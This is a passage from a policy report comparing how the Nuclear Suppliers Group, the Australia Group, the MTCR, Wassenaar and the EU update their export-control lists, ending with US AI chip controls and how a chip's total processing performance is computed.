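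The group's trigger list closely follows Zangger's but also covers technology, such as the design information needed to build a reactor. Members may normally export trigger-list items to a state without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards cover all of that state's nuclear activities. The dual-use list covers industrial equipment and materials that could also help make a bomb, and governments decide case by case whether to license their export. Article III.2 does not extend to technology or dual-use goods, as Tropepi (2026) told the treaty's review conference on behalf of the group's chair in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*. The dual-use list dates only from the 1990s, and Ian Stewart (2025) argues in *Finally a functional regime* that the group was incomplete until then.

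Government specialists discuss list changes in the Technical Experts Group. A separate Consultative Group handles the wider guidelines on nuclear supply, and the plenary takes the final decisions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) says it posts changes on its website after each plenary and sends the accumulated changes to the IAEA every three years for official publication. Each government chooses which publication to act on. The IAEA published the changes of 2023, 2024 and 2025 on 21 April 2026, so a government that waits for the IAEA could apply a 2023 change more than two years after one that follows the website.

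The 2025 change was typical in scale. The members revised the entry for turboexpanders, machines that chill a gas by letting it expand through a turbine. They lowered the outlet temperatures in the entry to match the machines' operating temperatures and added helium to the gases it covers.

### The full review of 2010 to 2013

Before 2010 the Nuclear Suppliers Group had changed its lists only piecemeal. In 2009 a technical working group on enrichment suggested a full review, partly because some of the control parameters were no longer meaningful. The plenary in Christchurch, New Zealand, launched the review in 2010.

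Evans reports that governments submitted about 120 proposals, mostly to modify existing entries. The technical group held nine official sessions of about a week each, and members also met informally and exchanged drafts on a secure website. They introduced a standard form for proposals. A government had to support its reasons with outside scientific evidence and describe the item's non-nuclear uses and how the change would affect trade in it.

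The members agreed to 54 of the proposals, or 45%. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Public Statement* (2013) records that the Prague plenary adopted 28 of these amendments in June 2013 and asked the IAEA to publish all 54.

Few of the changes removed a control. Evans interviewed participants and found that they wanted the lists to remain "non-proliferation proof" and thought licensing officers could take commercial interests into account. Members deleted an entry only when the listing itself burdened industry. Wassenaar, by contrast, often drops items that buyers can get elsewhere. The nuclear group's approach is safer if licensing works well, but exporters must keep applying for licences that governments will almost always grant.

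Evans says commercial concerns never prevented agreement on a proposal. Even so, an informal group that needed no ratifications let parameters become meaningless, then spent three years correcting them. That delay probably owes less to the need for consensus than to the lack of a regular review of the whole list. Wassenaar's experts handle about 60 proposals in a typical year, while the other regimes might handle only a few.

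Adopting the revised lists into national law added a further delay. By September 2014 the United States had adopted them but the EU had not, according to King's College London's *US adopts updated NSG control list* (2014).

### The Australia Group's lists

Fifteen governments founded the Australia Group in 1985, mainly in response to the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war. Its first mandatory list had five precursors. The group now maintains six lists: one of chemical precursors, two of dual-use equipment and related technology, and one each of biological agents, animal pathogens and plant pathogens. The precursor list leaves out finished nerve agents, which the Chemical Weapons Convention covers.

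The Australia Group concentrates on items that weapons programmes have used or sought, even if they are common. Its warning list of biological agents includes, for example, the bacterium that causes tetanus. According to a footnote, the organism is found everywhere but deserves caution because past weapons programmes acquired it. Listing the bacterium cannot stop anyone from obtaining it, but it can alert officials to a suspicious order.

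Australia always chairs the Australia Group and provides its secretariat, and the plenary usually meets in Paris. In 2014 Evans put the number of proposals at between zero and just under a dozen a year. The group had no permanent technical body, so it convened experts as subjects arose, such as synthetic biology in 2008.

Members can also change the lists between plenaries. They usually first consider a proposal at an intersessional meeting, and can then adopt it by a silence procedure, under which the change passes unless any member objects.

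### Novichok precursors in 2020

The group considered the precursors of the Novichok nerve agents at an intersessional meeting in Bratislava on 6 February 2020. On 28 February the chair announced that members had agreed to list them, according to the Australia Group (2020). They apparently used the silence procedure, since the chair said the agreement came after the meeting.

The listing added 24 chemicals, of which seven contain phosphorus and seventeen are amidines, a class of nitrogen compounds. Costanzi Research's *Australia Group update* explains that phosphorus-containing precursors for some of the Novichoks were already on the list because they are also precursors for older nerve agents.

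| | Agents: Chemical Weapons Convention | Precursors: Australia Group |
|---|---|---|
| Formal start | Proposal, 16 October 2018 | Meeting, 6 February 2020 |
| Decision | 27 November 2019, after 407 days | Announced 28 February 2020, after 22 days |
| Legal effect | 7 June 2020, after 600 days | 17 June 2020 in the United States, after 132 days |
| Whom it binds | All 193 parties | Exporters in countries that enact it |

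These figures overstate the group's advantage. The convention's parties had spent more than a year arguing over which agents to list, and the group acted 93 days after they agreed. According to Evans, the group normally prefers to let the convention's parties go first, but will probably seek its own consensus if they are deadlocked and time matters. The group could have listed the precursors at any time after the Salisbury attack, but took almost two years.

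The treaty change even took legal effect ten days before the United States enacted the group's decision in its export law, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions* (2020). The same rule added the virus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome and clarified a control on chambers for growing cells and microorganisms.

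Still, as Costanzi (2020) points out, the treaty parties added the agents to Schedule 1 but no precursors. The Australia Group's export list filled that gap, which mattered because a would-be weapons maker is more likely to order ingredients than a finished nerve agent.

### Why supplier groups can move faster

The Australia Group's small size cannot fully explain how quickly it updates its lists. It needs agreement from 43 participants, while the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, but Wassenaar is about as small and can still take years to add a technology. The Australia Group's members also agree more about who poses a threat. Evans notes that several states have blocked every list change in a regime for a year to make a wider political point, which is less likely in a group of allies and close partners.

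Technical delegates also help, because they can discuss a parameter away from public attention and often settle the wording with their counterparts in other capitals before the formal meeting. Evans found that they consider their own industries and how other governments will react, as well as technical questions.

The lists' lack of legal force is probably the main reason they can be updated quickly. When the Zangger Committee's members sent their 2025 revision to the IAEA, each reserved the right to use its discretion in implementing and interpreting the procedures, and to control items beyond those on the list. A government with minor doubts can therefore let a change pass. It would have more reason to object or ask for an exemption in a treaty body, where the change would bind it. But the lack of legal force also means that nobody can compel a member to enact what it has agreed to.

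### Lists that buyers had no part in making

Importing countries object that they are subject to lists on which they had no vote. During the negotiation of the Chemical Weapons Convention, developing countries worried that the Australia Group's controls would hinder ordinary trade in chemicals. Under Article XI of the convention, parties should avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development. Critics argue that the group's members breach this article when they restrict exports of unscheduled chemicals to other parties. Kelle, whom Evans quotes, counted 24 such chemicals among the 63 precursors then on the group's list. The group's 2020 additions widened the gap between its list and the convention's schedules.

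The group's defenders reply that the two sets of lists serve different purposes. The convention's schedules identify chemicals for which inspectors can usefully monitor production. Some precursors come too early in the production process for that, or are made in too many places, but a government can still check who is buying them.

That is a good reason to have two lists, but the complaint about who writes them remains. A chemical factory in a non-member country may need a foreign government's permission to buy an ingredient because of a list its own government could not amend. Not every government can join, either. The Zangger Committee admits only parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that are actual or potential nuclear suppliers, and existing members must agree unanimously. India and Pakistan have both applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and failed because they are outside the treaty,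 according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Outsiders also come under pressure to adopt the lists. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to control exports related to weapons of mass destruction, and the 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty encouraged states to draw on multilaterally agreed guidelines. Some outsiders adopt the lists willingly. In October 2025, Albania and Montenegro declared that they would adhere to the Australia Group's rules without being members (University of Liège, 2025). The Nuclear Suppliers Group has consulted outsiders, including at a seminar with African states during its 2025 plenary week. Such meetings may improve a list, but they do not give outsiders a vote. Giving every importing state a vote would remove much of the unfairness, but it would probably also make updates much slower.

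### Russia and the two groups since 2025

The war in Ukraine strained all the supplier regimes in 2025, but they still made incremental list updates, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls* by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. SIPRI reports that a Russian veto held up several additions to the Wassenaar lists.

Russia has the same veto in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, yet Tropepi reports list changes following the plenaries of 2023, 2024 and 2025. One likely reason is that Russia exports reactors and fuel, and common conditions of supply protect its companies from less scrupulous competitors. The recent changes were also modest. One corrected a temperature range for turboexpanders, which is little evidence of whether Russia would accept a new control that its industry disliked. In 2024 the members endorsed a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial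 practice, which concluded that the special rules on enrichment exports needed no change.

Russia cannot veto decisions in the Australia Group because it is not a member. But because Russia and China are both outside the group, a precursor that the group lists remains uncontrolled in those countries unless their governments restrict it.

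## Missile Technology Control Regime: reinterpreting a number that cannot be changed

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is the supplier regime for missiles and drones. Its 35 members, including the United States and Russia, decide by consensus and regularly agree on small changes to their control list. For example, the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) marks one new change, to an entry on maraging steel, a very strong alloy. But the regime's central threshold has stayed the same since 1987. When the United States could not persuade the other members to treat slower drones more leniently, it changed how it applied the threshold to its own exports.

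### Where 500 kg and 300 km came from

The regime puts its most sensitive items in Category I. These include complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can deliver a payload of at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km, and their major parts, such as rocket stages and engines. The guidelines call for "a strong presumption to deny" such exports, so members should approve them only rarely. The guidelines prohibit exports of production facilities for Category I systems. Category II contains less sensitive items, many of them dual-use, which members have more freedom to approve case by case. As in the other supplier regimes, these rules are not legally binding.

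Richard Speier, who helped negotiate the guidelines for the United States, explained that 500 kg is the mass of a relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon and 300 km is the strategic distance in the smallest regions where the negotiators thought a nuclear war likely (quoted in Spector, 2018, *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*). A Canadian government release cited by Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, gives much the same reasons and adds that governments found 300 km a convenient and workable figure to build export controls around.

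The 500 kg figure was therefore based on a heavy, crude nuclear warhead, and within a few years this proved too narrow. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological missile warheads, which can weigh far less. In 1992 and 1993 the members kept the 500 kg threshold but added new rules. A new entry, Item 19, required a licence for any missile with a range of at least 300 km, whatever its payload. The members also extended the presumption of denial to any missile, listed or not, that the exporting government believes the buyer intends to use to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

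### Counting range and payload

A missile cannot fly as far with a heavier warhead, so its maker can advertise the same missile with different combinations of range and payload. Suppose a manufacturer advertises a cruise missile as carrying 400 kg for 400 km. If it could also carry 500 kg for 320 km, it belongs in Category I despite the advertised figures, because the annex instructs governments to take account of the trade-off between range and payload. The MTCR Handbook's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* warns that a system's inherent capability may differ significantly from the manufacturer's specifications.

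For years the annex did not define "range" or "payload". Some members calculated a cruise missile's range at an inefficient altitude and then argued that they could export it, according to Speier in the Arms Control Association's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes*. The members agreed on definitions at their 2002 plenary in Warsaw. The range of a drone or cruise missile is now the greatest distance it can fly one way, with full fuel, in still air and at its most fuel-efficient speed and altitude. Governments must ignore external limits such as the reach of the vehicle's radio link. A drone built to patrol 200 km from its base and return therefore has a range of at least 400 km. Payload is whatever the vehicle can carry beyond what keeps it flying, so a drone's cameras count as well as its bombs.

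The Warsaw definitions tightened the threshold without changing either number. Counting rules can tighten a compute threshold in the same way, and the European Commission has issued guidelines on how to count training compute. In Warsaw, though, all 33 countries that were then members agreed on the new definitions and wrote them into the annex.

### How large drones came under a missile rule

The regime has covered drones since its original 1987 guidelines, which named target and reconnaissance drones alongside cruise missiles and exempted only aircraft with a pilot on board. The drafters presumably saw that a buyer could replace a drone's cameras with a warhead. Military drones were still at an early stage of development, so the wording affected few sales at the time.

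Later drones, such as the MQ-9 Reaper, an American surveillance and strike drone, were large enough to meet both parts of the threshold. US officials had to start from a presumption against exporting the Reaper. The regime did not cover the F-16 fighter, however much it could carry, because it has a pilot.

The presumption did not stop every sale. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) records American exports of Category I drones to four members, France, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom. It also cites reports of such exports by two non-members, China and the United Arab Emirates. China had nonetheless agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. An Emirati official denied that the country makes or exports Category I drones. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American air power think tank, argued that the restrictions were driving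 US partners to buy from China, which gained influence and intelligence from the sales.

### A speed limit the members did not adopt

The United States first suggested a change at the October 2017 plenary. Its white paper would have moved any air vehicle slower than 650 km/h to Category II, according to Defense News' *Here's how the Trump administration could make it easier to sell military* (2017). A State Department official confirmed that the paper existed and that American negotiators were focusing on speed, but would not confirm the figure.

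A formal proposal followed in March 2018. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020), by the assistant secretary of state then responsible for the subject, gives the proposed speed limit for unmanned aerial systems (UAS) as 800 km/h. The proposal included a method for determining a drone's speed, which the annex lacked, and defined "cruise missile", because cruise missiles were to keep their existing treatment. Speed was a rough proxy for danger, since faster vehicles are generally thought to be more effective at delivering weapons.

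Members discussed the idea at five meetings of technical experts, two policy meetings and two plenaries, and the United States revised it several times in response to their comments. Ford wrote that many members supported it but that "foot-dragging by some" had prevented agreement. He added that a single country, "for instance, a bellicose geopolitical revisionist", could hold up a reform indefinitely. He presumably meant Russia, since China has no vote.

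That account comes from the side that lost. The regime keeps its records confidential, so outsiders cannot check who objected or why. At least one serious objection was unrelated to great-power rivalry. In a February 2018 speech quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that a concession on drones could legitimise a later one on ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads. Armies increasingly use those missiles in ordinary warfare too, so the same argument could be made for them.

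### July 2020: overcoming the presumption in advance

On 24 July 2020 the United States adopted much of the failed proposal as national policy. The State Department's announcement, *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy* (Ortagus, 2020), said the government would "invoke its national discretion" to treat Category I drones with a maximum airspeed below 800 km/h as Category II.

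Ford defends this by pointing to the word "presumption". The guidelines prohibit exports of Category I production facilities, but set only a presumption against other Category I exports. Like the presumption of innocence, it must be possible to overcome. The guidelines also leave each decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. The United States could therefore announce that it considered the presumption overcome for slower drones. Ford complained that most participants had been treating the presumption as a simple ban.

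He was right about the text, but the last step is harder to accept. In court, evidence about one defendant overcomes the presumption of innocence, and under the guidelines exceptions are meant to be rare. Declaring the presumption overcome for a whole class of aircraft, before anyone has applied to export one, comes very close to moving the class into Category II, which the members had not agreed to do. Under the policy, though, officials would still assess every sale and refuse exports of production facilities or the technology to develop or produce complete Category I drones.

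In January 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the policy into its rules for civilian and dual-use exports. BIS's *UAV Policy Update* explains that the slower drones kept their old classification and still needed a licence for every destination except Canada. Only the way officials reviewed applications changed. The Biden administration kept the policy.

### Two more reinterpretations in 2025

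President Biden signed wider guidance on 3 January 2025, shortly before leaving office. It took effect immediately, but the government did not release the full text, according to Breaking Defense (2025). According to the White House summary, *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025), the guidance gave officials more flexibility to support certain Category I missiles, drones and space launch vehicles for some partners with strong export controls. It still ruled out complete production facilities and kept a general policy against helping non-members acquire Category I military missiles.

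In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, Van Diepen compared the guidance with the policy in place since 1993 and concluded that it widened the "rare occasions" on which Washington would export Category I systems, and apparently ended its traditional refusal to export any to non-members. He also objected to the softer treatment of space launch vehicles. Western governments had opposed Iranian and North Korean space launchers by arguing that launchers and ballistic missiles are essentially interchangeable, and the new guidance weakened that argument. In 2018 he had warned that leniency towards drones could spread to missiles. By 2025 American policy had become more lenient on missiles too, though not necessarily because of the drone decision.

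On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Gordon, 2025) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had approved the change. Officials now judge each sale under the general US policy on conventional arms, which takes non-proliferation into account. The wording that the Congressional Research Service quotes has no speed limit. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a report that the change would clear the way for Saudi Arabia, which is not an MTCR member, to buy more than 100 Reaper drones.

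| Period | Written threshold | How US officials review a Reaper export |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2020 | 500 kg, 300 km | Strong presumption of denial |
| From July 2020 | 500 kg, 300 km | Case by case, as if in Category II, because it flies below 800 km/h |
| From January 2025 | 500 kg, 300 km | As before, with more flexibility on Category I systems for certain partners |
| From September 2025 | 500 kg, 300 km | Much like a crewed fighter aircraft |

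The United States has since loosened its rules for some civilian drones as well. Mondaq's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements for Certain Civil UAV Exports* describes an interim final rule that took effect immediately, with public comments open until 19 February 2026.

China revised its own drone export controls on 19 October 2026, effective 18 November. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the revision tightened the rules on some higher-risk items and simplified them for products now in wide civilian use. The Chinese government could rewrite its controls within a month because it needed nobody else's agreement.

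### Repair or bad precedent

Supporters see reinterpretation as the only way to keep an outdated rule workable. Ford argued that the presumption of denial did not stop drones from spreading, because non-members sold them anyway, often with less care about the buyer. Members lost sales, and with them some influence over how the drones were used. He also thought a regime unable to adapt might eventually break. CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* similarly defends the January 2025 guidance as a way to strengthen allies and American industry while preventing nuclear proliferation.

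The evidence on drones themselves is fairly favorable to the supporters. Experts have worried for at least 25 years that someone might convert a drone into a cruise missile or use one to spread chemical or biological agents. But the Congressional Research Service notes that RAND studies from 2014 and 2018 played down the danger that drones would help spread such weapons. It also says it is unclear whether any country is seeking drones to build cruise missiles.

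The critics are more concerned about the method. A US official quoted in Reuters' *Trump aims to sidestep another arms pact to sell more US drones* (2020) warned that reinterpretation could undermine compliance by countries such as Russia. Van Diepen expects other governments to claim the same discretion when they want to supply missile technology to America's adversaries, perhaps by describing it as equipment for space launches. These are predictions, but their reasoning is hard to fault, because nothing in Ford's argument applies only to slow drones or only to the United States. If Russia declared the presumption overcome for a type of missile that one of its partners wanted, the United States could object to the sale but would struggle to dispute Russia's reasoning.

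The argument also provides no stopping point. The American speed limit rose from 650 km/h in the first reported proposal to 800 km/h, and the announced test had no speed limit. After the September 2025 change, the Washington Institute wrote that it was still unclear whether the government would set principles for which drones it would export and to whom.

If nobody can formally revise a threshold, whoever applies it will change it by interpretation. Under the MTCR, each exporting government applies the threshold, and each also wants its own manufacturers to win sales. A government can act quickly, but no other member examines its reasoning or votes on the decision, and the published threshold becomes a poor guide to what that government will allow.

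The members who opposed the American proposal probably ended up worse off than if they had accepted it. The proposal would have given all 35 members a common speed limit, a way to measure speed and a definition of a cruise missile. By blocking it, they kept the old numbers in the annex but lost any say in how the United States applied them.

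## What states do when one member blocks a list change

The United States reinterpreted the missile rules on its own. When Russia blocked additions to the Wassenaar list, a group of other members worked together to write the blocked controls into their own export laws in similar terms. The United States then waived licence requirements for countries whose controls matched its own. In 2025 the EU adopted such controls for all 27 member states at once.

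### What Russia blocked

Most public accounts of the vetoes come from governments that wanted the new controls. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) says only that Russia "is reported" to be holding up new controls, and cites testimony to a US Senate committee and think-tank papers. The Commission was more direct by September 2025, when its *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributed the small number of list changes agreed in 2024 to Russia's behaviour. SIPRI, which has no stake in the dispute, also blames a Russian veto.

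The best guide to what Russia blocked is what other members later controlled without it. *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (Helder, 2025) lists the EU's 2025 additions, which include quantum computers and the cooling systems and signal amplifiers they need, machines for making and inspecting chips, certain advanced chips, coatings for high temperatures, and 3D-printing machines. The American rule of September 2024 covered many of the same items. The EU update is an inexact guide because it also contained items that the supplier regimes had approved in the usual way.

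Russia has let some additions through since 2022, although Helder writes that it has "consistently vetoed" them. Controls on sub-orbital spacecraft passed in 2024, for example, and the EU's update that year included the regimes' 2023 decisions on nuclear equipment, toxins, chemical precursors and noise reduction equipment, according to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). Russia seems to have allowed narrow additions and blocked those that extended controls to a whole new field, which are the ones a list of sensitive technology most needs.

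### Enacting the same text at home

By the time a proposal fails at Wassenaar, specialists have usually drafted an entry and debated its parameters, so any government that likes the draft can enact it in its own law. The governments below did so or adopted related controls, according to the European Commission's white paper (for 2023) and CSIS (for 2024).

| Date | Government | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
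| 23 May 2023 | Japan | Chipmaking equipment |
| 31 May 2023 | Spain | Quantum computing, 3D printing, other emerging technologies |
| 23 June 2023 | Netherlands | Chipmaking equipment |
| 2 February 2024 | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March 2024 | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors, 3D printing |
| 19 June 2024 | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
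| 6 September 2024 | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, advanced transistors, 3D printing |
| 8 September 2024 | Japan | Semiconductors, quantum computing, scanning electron microscopes |

Some national lists had other origins. In June 2023 Lithuania banned exports of goods including aircraft engines and measuring devices, to limit what hostile states could use in the war on Ukraine. It identified the goods by customs code.

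The next step is to keep the new controls from obstructing trade between the states that share them. *Commerce levies controls on quantum, semiconductor tech, with new exception for partners* (Fortnam, 2024) reported that the US Commerce Department did this with a new licence exception. The exception, called IEC for "implemented export controls", lets companies ship the newly controlled items without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on advanced technologies* says that a government table shows which countries qualify for which items.

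Suppose an American company makes cooling systems for quantum computers. It can ship them at once if the table lists the buyer's country for that item. Otherwise, it must apply for a licence unless another exception covers the sale. CSIS counted 24 technologies and 11 eligible countries (Japan, Australia and nine in Europe), though not every country qualified for every technology.

The EU has a similar waiver. According to Bora and Rueda (2025), its general export authorisations let companies send certain listed goods to allies such as the United States and Japan without an individual licence.

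The American exception also gives other governments a reason to copy the text, since their companies can then buy American equipment with less delay. But the US government decides whose controls count as equivalent, so a partner could lose the benefit if it doesn't match a later American change.

### Gaps between the national lists

Since 2021, EU law has let member states coordinate their national lists. A member state may cite public security or human rights to control an item that is not on the EU's common list. The Commission publishes these national entries in a compilation, and other member states may then require licences for the same items. The first compilation appeared in October 2023.

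The European Commission found this mechanism weak. A government does not have to consult the others before adopting a list, and it may never learn whether they applied it too. Most member states applied the compilation, or planned to, through catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items when their intended use or user is of concern. Officials typically notify exporters of these controls individually and privately, so no public record shows which controls apply where. Some governments lack the legal power to copy another's list.

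Goods also move freely within the EU. A Spanish company that cannot get a licence to export a machine from Spain could sell it to a customer in a member state that does not control it, and that customer could legally export it. Spanish manufacturers would then lose business because of Spain's rule, while the final buyer could still get the machine.

Even close allies can choose different parameters. The Dutch controls of June 2023 followed American pressure over ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. One parameter for these machines is overlay accuracy, which measures in nanometres how precisely they align one layer of a chip with another. In October 2023, less than four months after the Dutch controls, the United States raised its own limit from 1.5 to 2.4 nanometres for certain Chinese buyers, which subjected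 Dutch exports of two older ASML models to American controls. Bora and Rueda explain that these machines contained too little American technology to meet the usual 25% threshold, so Washington lowered the threshold to zero.

### The EU's delegated act

In its white paper, the Commission proposed adding the blocked items to Annex I, the common list that binds all member states. Parliament and the Council could do this through ordinary legislation, but both would have to adopt it. A delegated act would be quicker, but Article 17 of the Dual-Use Regulation lets the Commission update the list only in line with commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the supplier regimes, or under treaties. In January 2024 the Commission said it could consider a delegated act if member states later confirmed that they had made such commitments.

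In the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the White Paper on Export Controls* (2024), the governments responded that ordinary legislation was unsuitable and asked for an analysis of whether Article 17 could support "temporarily introducing new items". Export Compliance Daily's *EU pursuing new law to adopt Wassenaar controls vetoed by Russia* (2024) reports that Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade chief, welcomed the governments' commitment to work on the blocked controls.

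On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items. The Commission sent the documents to Parliament and the Council on 5 June, consulted national experts a week later and adopted the new list on 8 September. Parliament had until 8 November to object, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* reports that the list appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 14 November, after the objection period. The list took effect the next day, 176 days after the member states' notice. Holland High Tech, citing the Financial Times, describes this as the first time since the 2022 invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus.

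### Is a promise without the regime a commitment?

The European Commission states in the act's explanatory memorandum that its power extends to commitments not yet on the Wassenaar list. The legal argument depends on the words "accepted as members", which the Commission reads to mean that a state can accept a commitment as a Wassenaar member even if Wassenaar has not adopted it. Article 17 does not expressly require the regime itself to have agreed.

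There is a good case against that reading. Under a consensus rule, a promise that some members make after a veto looks more like a side agreement than a commitment of membership. The Council's conclusions describe the existing use of Article 17 as incorporating controls agreed in the regimes or required by treaties. The Commission itself had written in the white paper that the EU could not adopt uniform controls independently of the regimes, except in very limited areas. Cyprus does not belong to Wassenaar and so cannot have accepted anything as a member, which may be why the act says that the states accepted the commitments "also as members" of the Arrangement.

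The Commission's reading fits the wording well enough, though it goes beyond what the drafters probably intended. The Commission relied on acceptance by all 27 EU governments, and its reading does not depend on how many of Wassenaar's 42 members support a control. The EU in effect replaced one consensus rule with another, among states that agree more often. A single EU government could probably have stopped the 2025 additions by refusing to join the notice.

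That helped with the governments' other worry, about power. The Council had insisted that national controls "remain a Member State competence". Six days before the Commission acted, Bora and Rueda called resistance from larger member states a major obstacle and quoted the French and German defence ministers, who said that "the Commission has no role to play" in export controls. The ministers may have been thinking mainly of arms exports, since the accompanying example is a joint fighter aircraft programme. The 2025 act did not require governments to give up the choice of items, since they had already accepted the commitments that the Commission then gave uniform legal force.

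But the additions look less temporary than the Council suggested. The act's two articles set no end date, and the EU used the same route again in 2026. The Brussels Times reported that the update announced on 14 September included further commitments that member states had accepted within Wassenaar. The 2026 additions included equipment for inspecting the masks used in chipmaking, machines that clean single wafers, some advanced computing chips, and 3D printers for energetic materials, which include explosives. The list took effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master*. Wassenaar's chair had reported no new controls from the 2025 plenary, so most of the chip-related additions presumably came from the member states' own commitments.

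Parliament and the Council gave the Commission only a five-year power to make these updates, starting on 9 September 2021. The European Commission's *Report on the delegation of power to adopt delegated acts* (July 2026) counts seven uses of the power, six of them list updates, and argues for a tacit extension of another five years. Under the regulation, the report was due nine months before the term ended, but it came less than seven weeks before.

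### A faster list with a shorter reach

The first round of this workaround took almost two and a half years, from Spain's national list to the EU-wide controls. That is nearly as long as the three years an addition at Wassenaar can take. States that acted early had protection sooner, but with the gaps already described. Now that the EU has a legal route, it can add blocked items every year.

CSIS considers three ways around Russia's veto and finds problems with all of them. Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member, and expulsion would need Russia's own vote and might drive out other members. A new regime would be hard to negotiate, and European governments would worry that China would see it as a provocation. Abandoning Wassenaar could also disrupt the many national laws that rely on its lists. Licence exceptions are more flexible, but they work only if governments know which companies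 matter in each technology. If partners do not adopt equivalent controls, the United States may return to imposing its rules on foreign companies, as it did with ASML.

European industry groups differ on the remedy. VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 engineering companies, wanted Wassenaar members to enact the controls under discussion whatever Russia did. Two Swedish associations preferred a separate EU regime. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU was more worried about small companies that have to follow conflicting national rules.

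The common EU list removes some of those conflicts, but more than half of the member states still add their own controls, according to the European Parliament briefing that WorldECR summarises. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published another compilation of national lists in July 2026. The common list can also differ between languages. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation correcting certain language versions of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) corrected errors in the Hungarian, Lithuanian, Slovak and Swedish versions of the list.

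The greater loss is to countries outside the coalition. Wassenaar is useful partly because it gives non-members such as Singapore and Israel one list to copy. For the blocked technologies, they have to choose between American, Japanese and European lists. India belongs to Wassenaar but is not among the eleven countries that CSIS counted. Turkey is also a member, and the Parliament briefing lists it among the countries through which Western components still reach Russia. According to CSIS, fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict controls, and nearly 150 others are in a "grey zone" of weak oversight. Japan's trade ministry has proposed working with some non-members, including Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines.

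Russia's veto now achieves less than it once did because other suppliers can still restrict exports of what they make. But the veto keeps Russia free of any commitment to restrict its own exports of the same items. This matters little to the coalition for advanced lithography machines, which Russia cannot supply, but it would matter much more for a technology that Russia or another country outside the coalition could sell.

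## US controls on AI chips: changing the parameters by interim final rule

The US Commerce Department can change its own limits on AI chips in a day, whereas the governments that worked around Russia's veto took more than two years to arrive at common controls. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security has rewritten the limits repeatedly since October 2022, usually to stop sales to China and once, in January 2026, to allow sales it had been refusing.

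### Why one department can act in a day

American agencies normally have to publish a draft regulation, take comments on it and wait before the final version takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from these requirements, so the Bureau of Industry and Security often issues an interim final rule and takes comments afterwards. It introduced the first AI chip controls this way, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Parts of that rule took effect on the day of its release, 7 October 2022, and the rest within two weeks. Comments were due by 12 December, but the bureau later extended the deadline to 31 January 2023.

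The Bureau of Industry and Security answered the comments in its next major rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023). Companies had asked for advance consultation and more time to prepare. The bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. It had consulted its technical advisory committees beforehand, and it had chosen an interim rule because it expected to need to correct some unintended effects.

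The government can act faster still by informing a single chipmaker by letter that a particular product now needs a licence. The requirement applies as soon as the company is informed, with no published rule. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) notes that the October 2022 rule followed notices of this kind to Nvidia and AMD in late August.

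Under its foreign direct product rules, the US can also require a licence for chips made abroad with American software or equipment. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, and under these rules Washington could restrict their sale to China without asking Taiwan to change its law.

### Computing a chip's score

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, which many developers used to train the models of 2023 and 2024, can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 989 × 16 = 15,824. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, at 1,979 trillion, but its score is almost the same, at 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Multiplying by bit length therefore puts chips built for different number formats on one scale. A chip's highest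 score in any format counts as its TPP.

The score is based on a chip's peak speed, which no real training run reaches. The 400 trillion useful operations a second in the earlier training example would be about 40% of an H100's peak.

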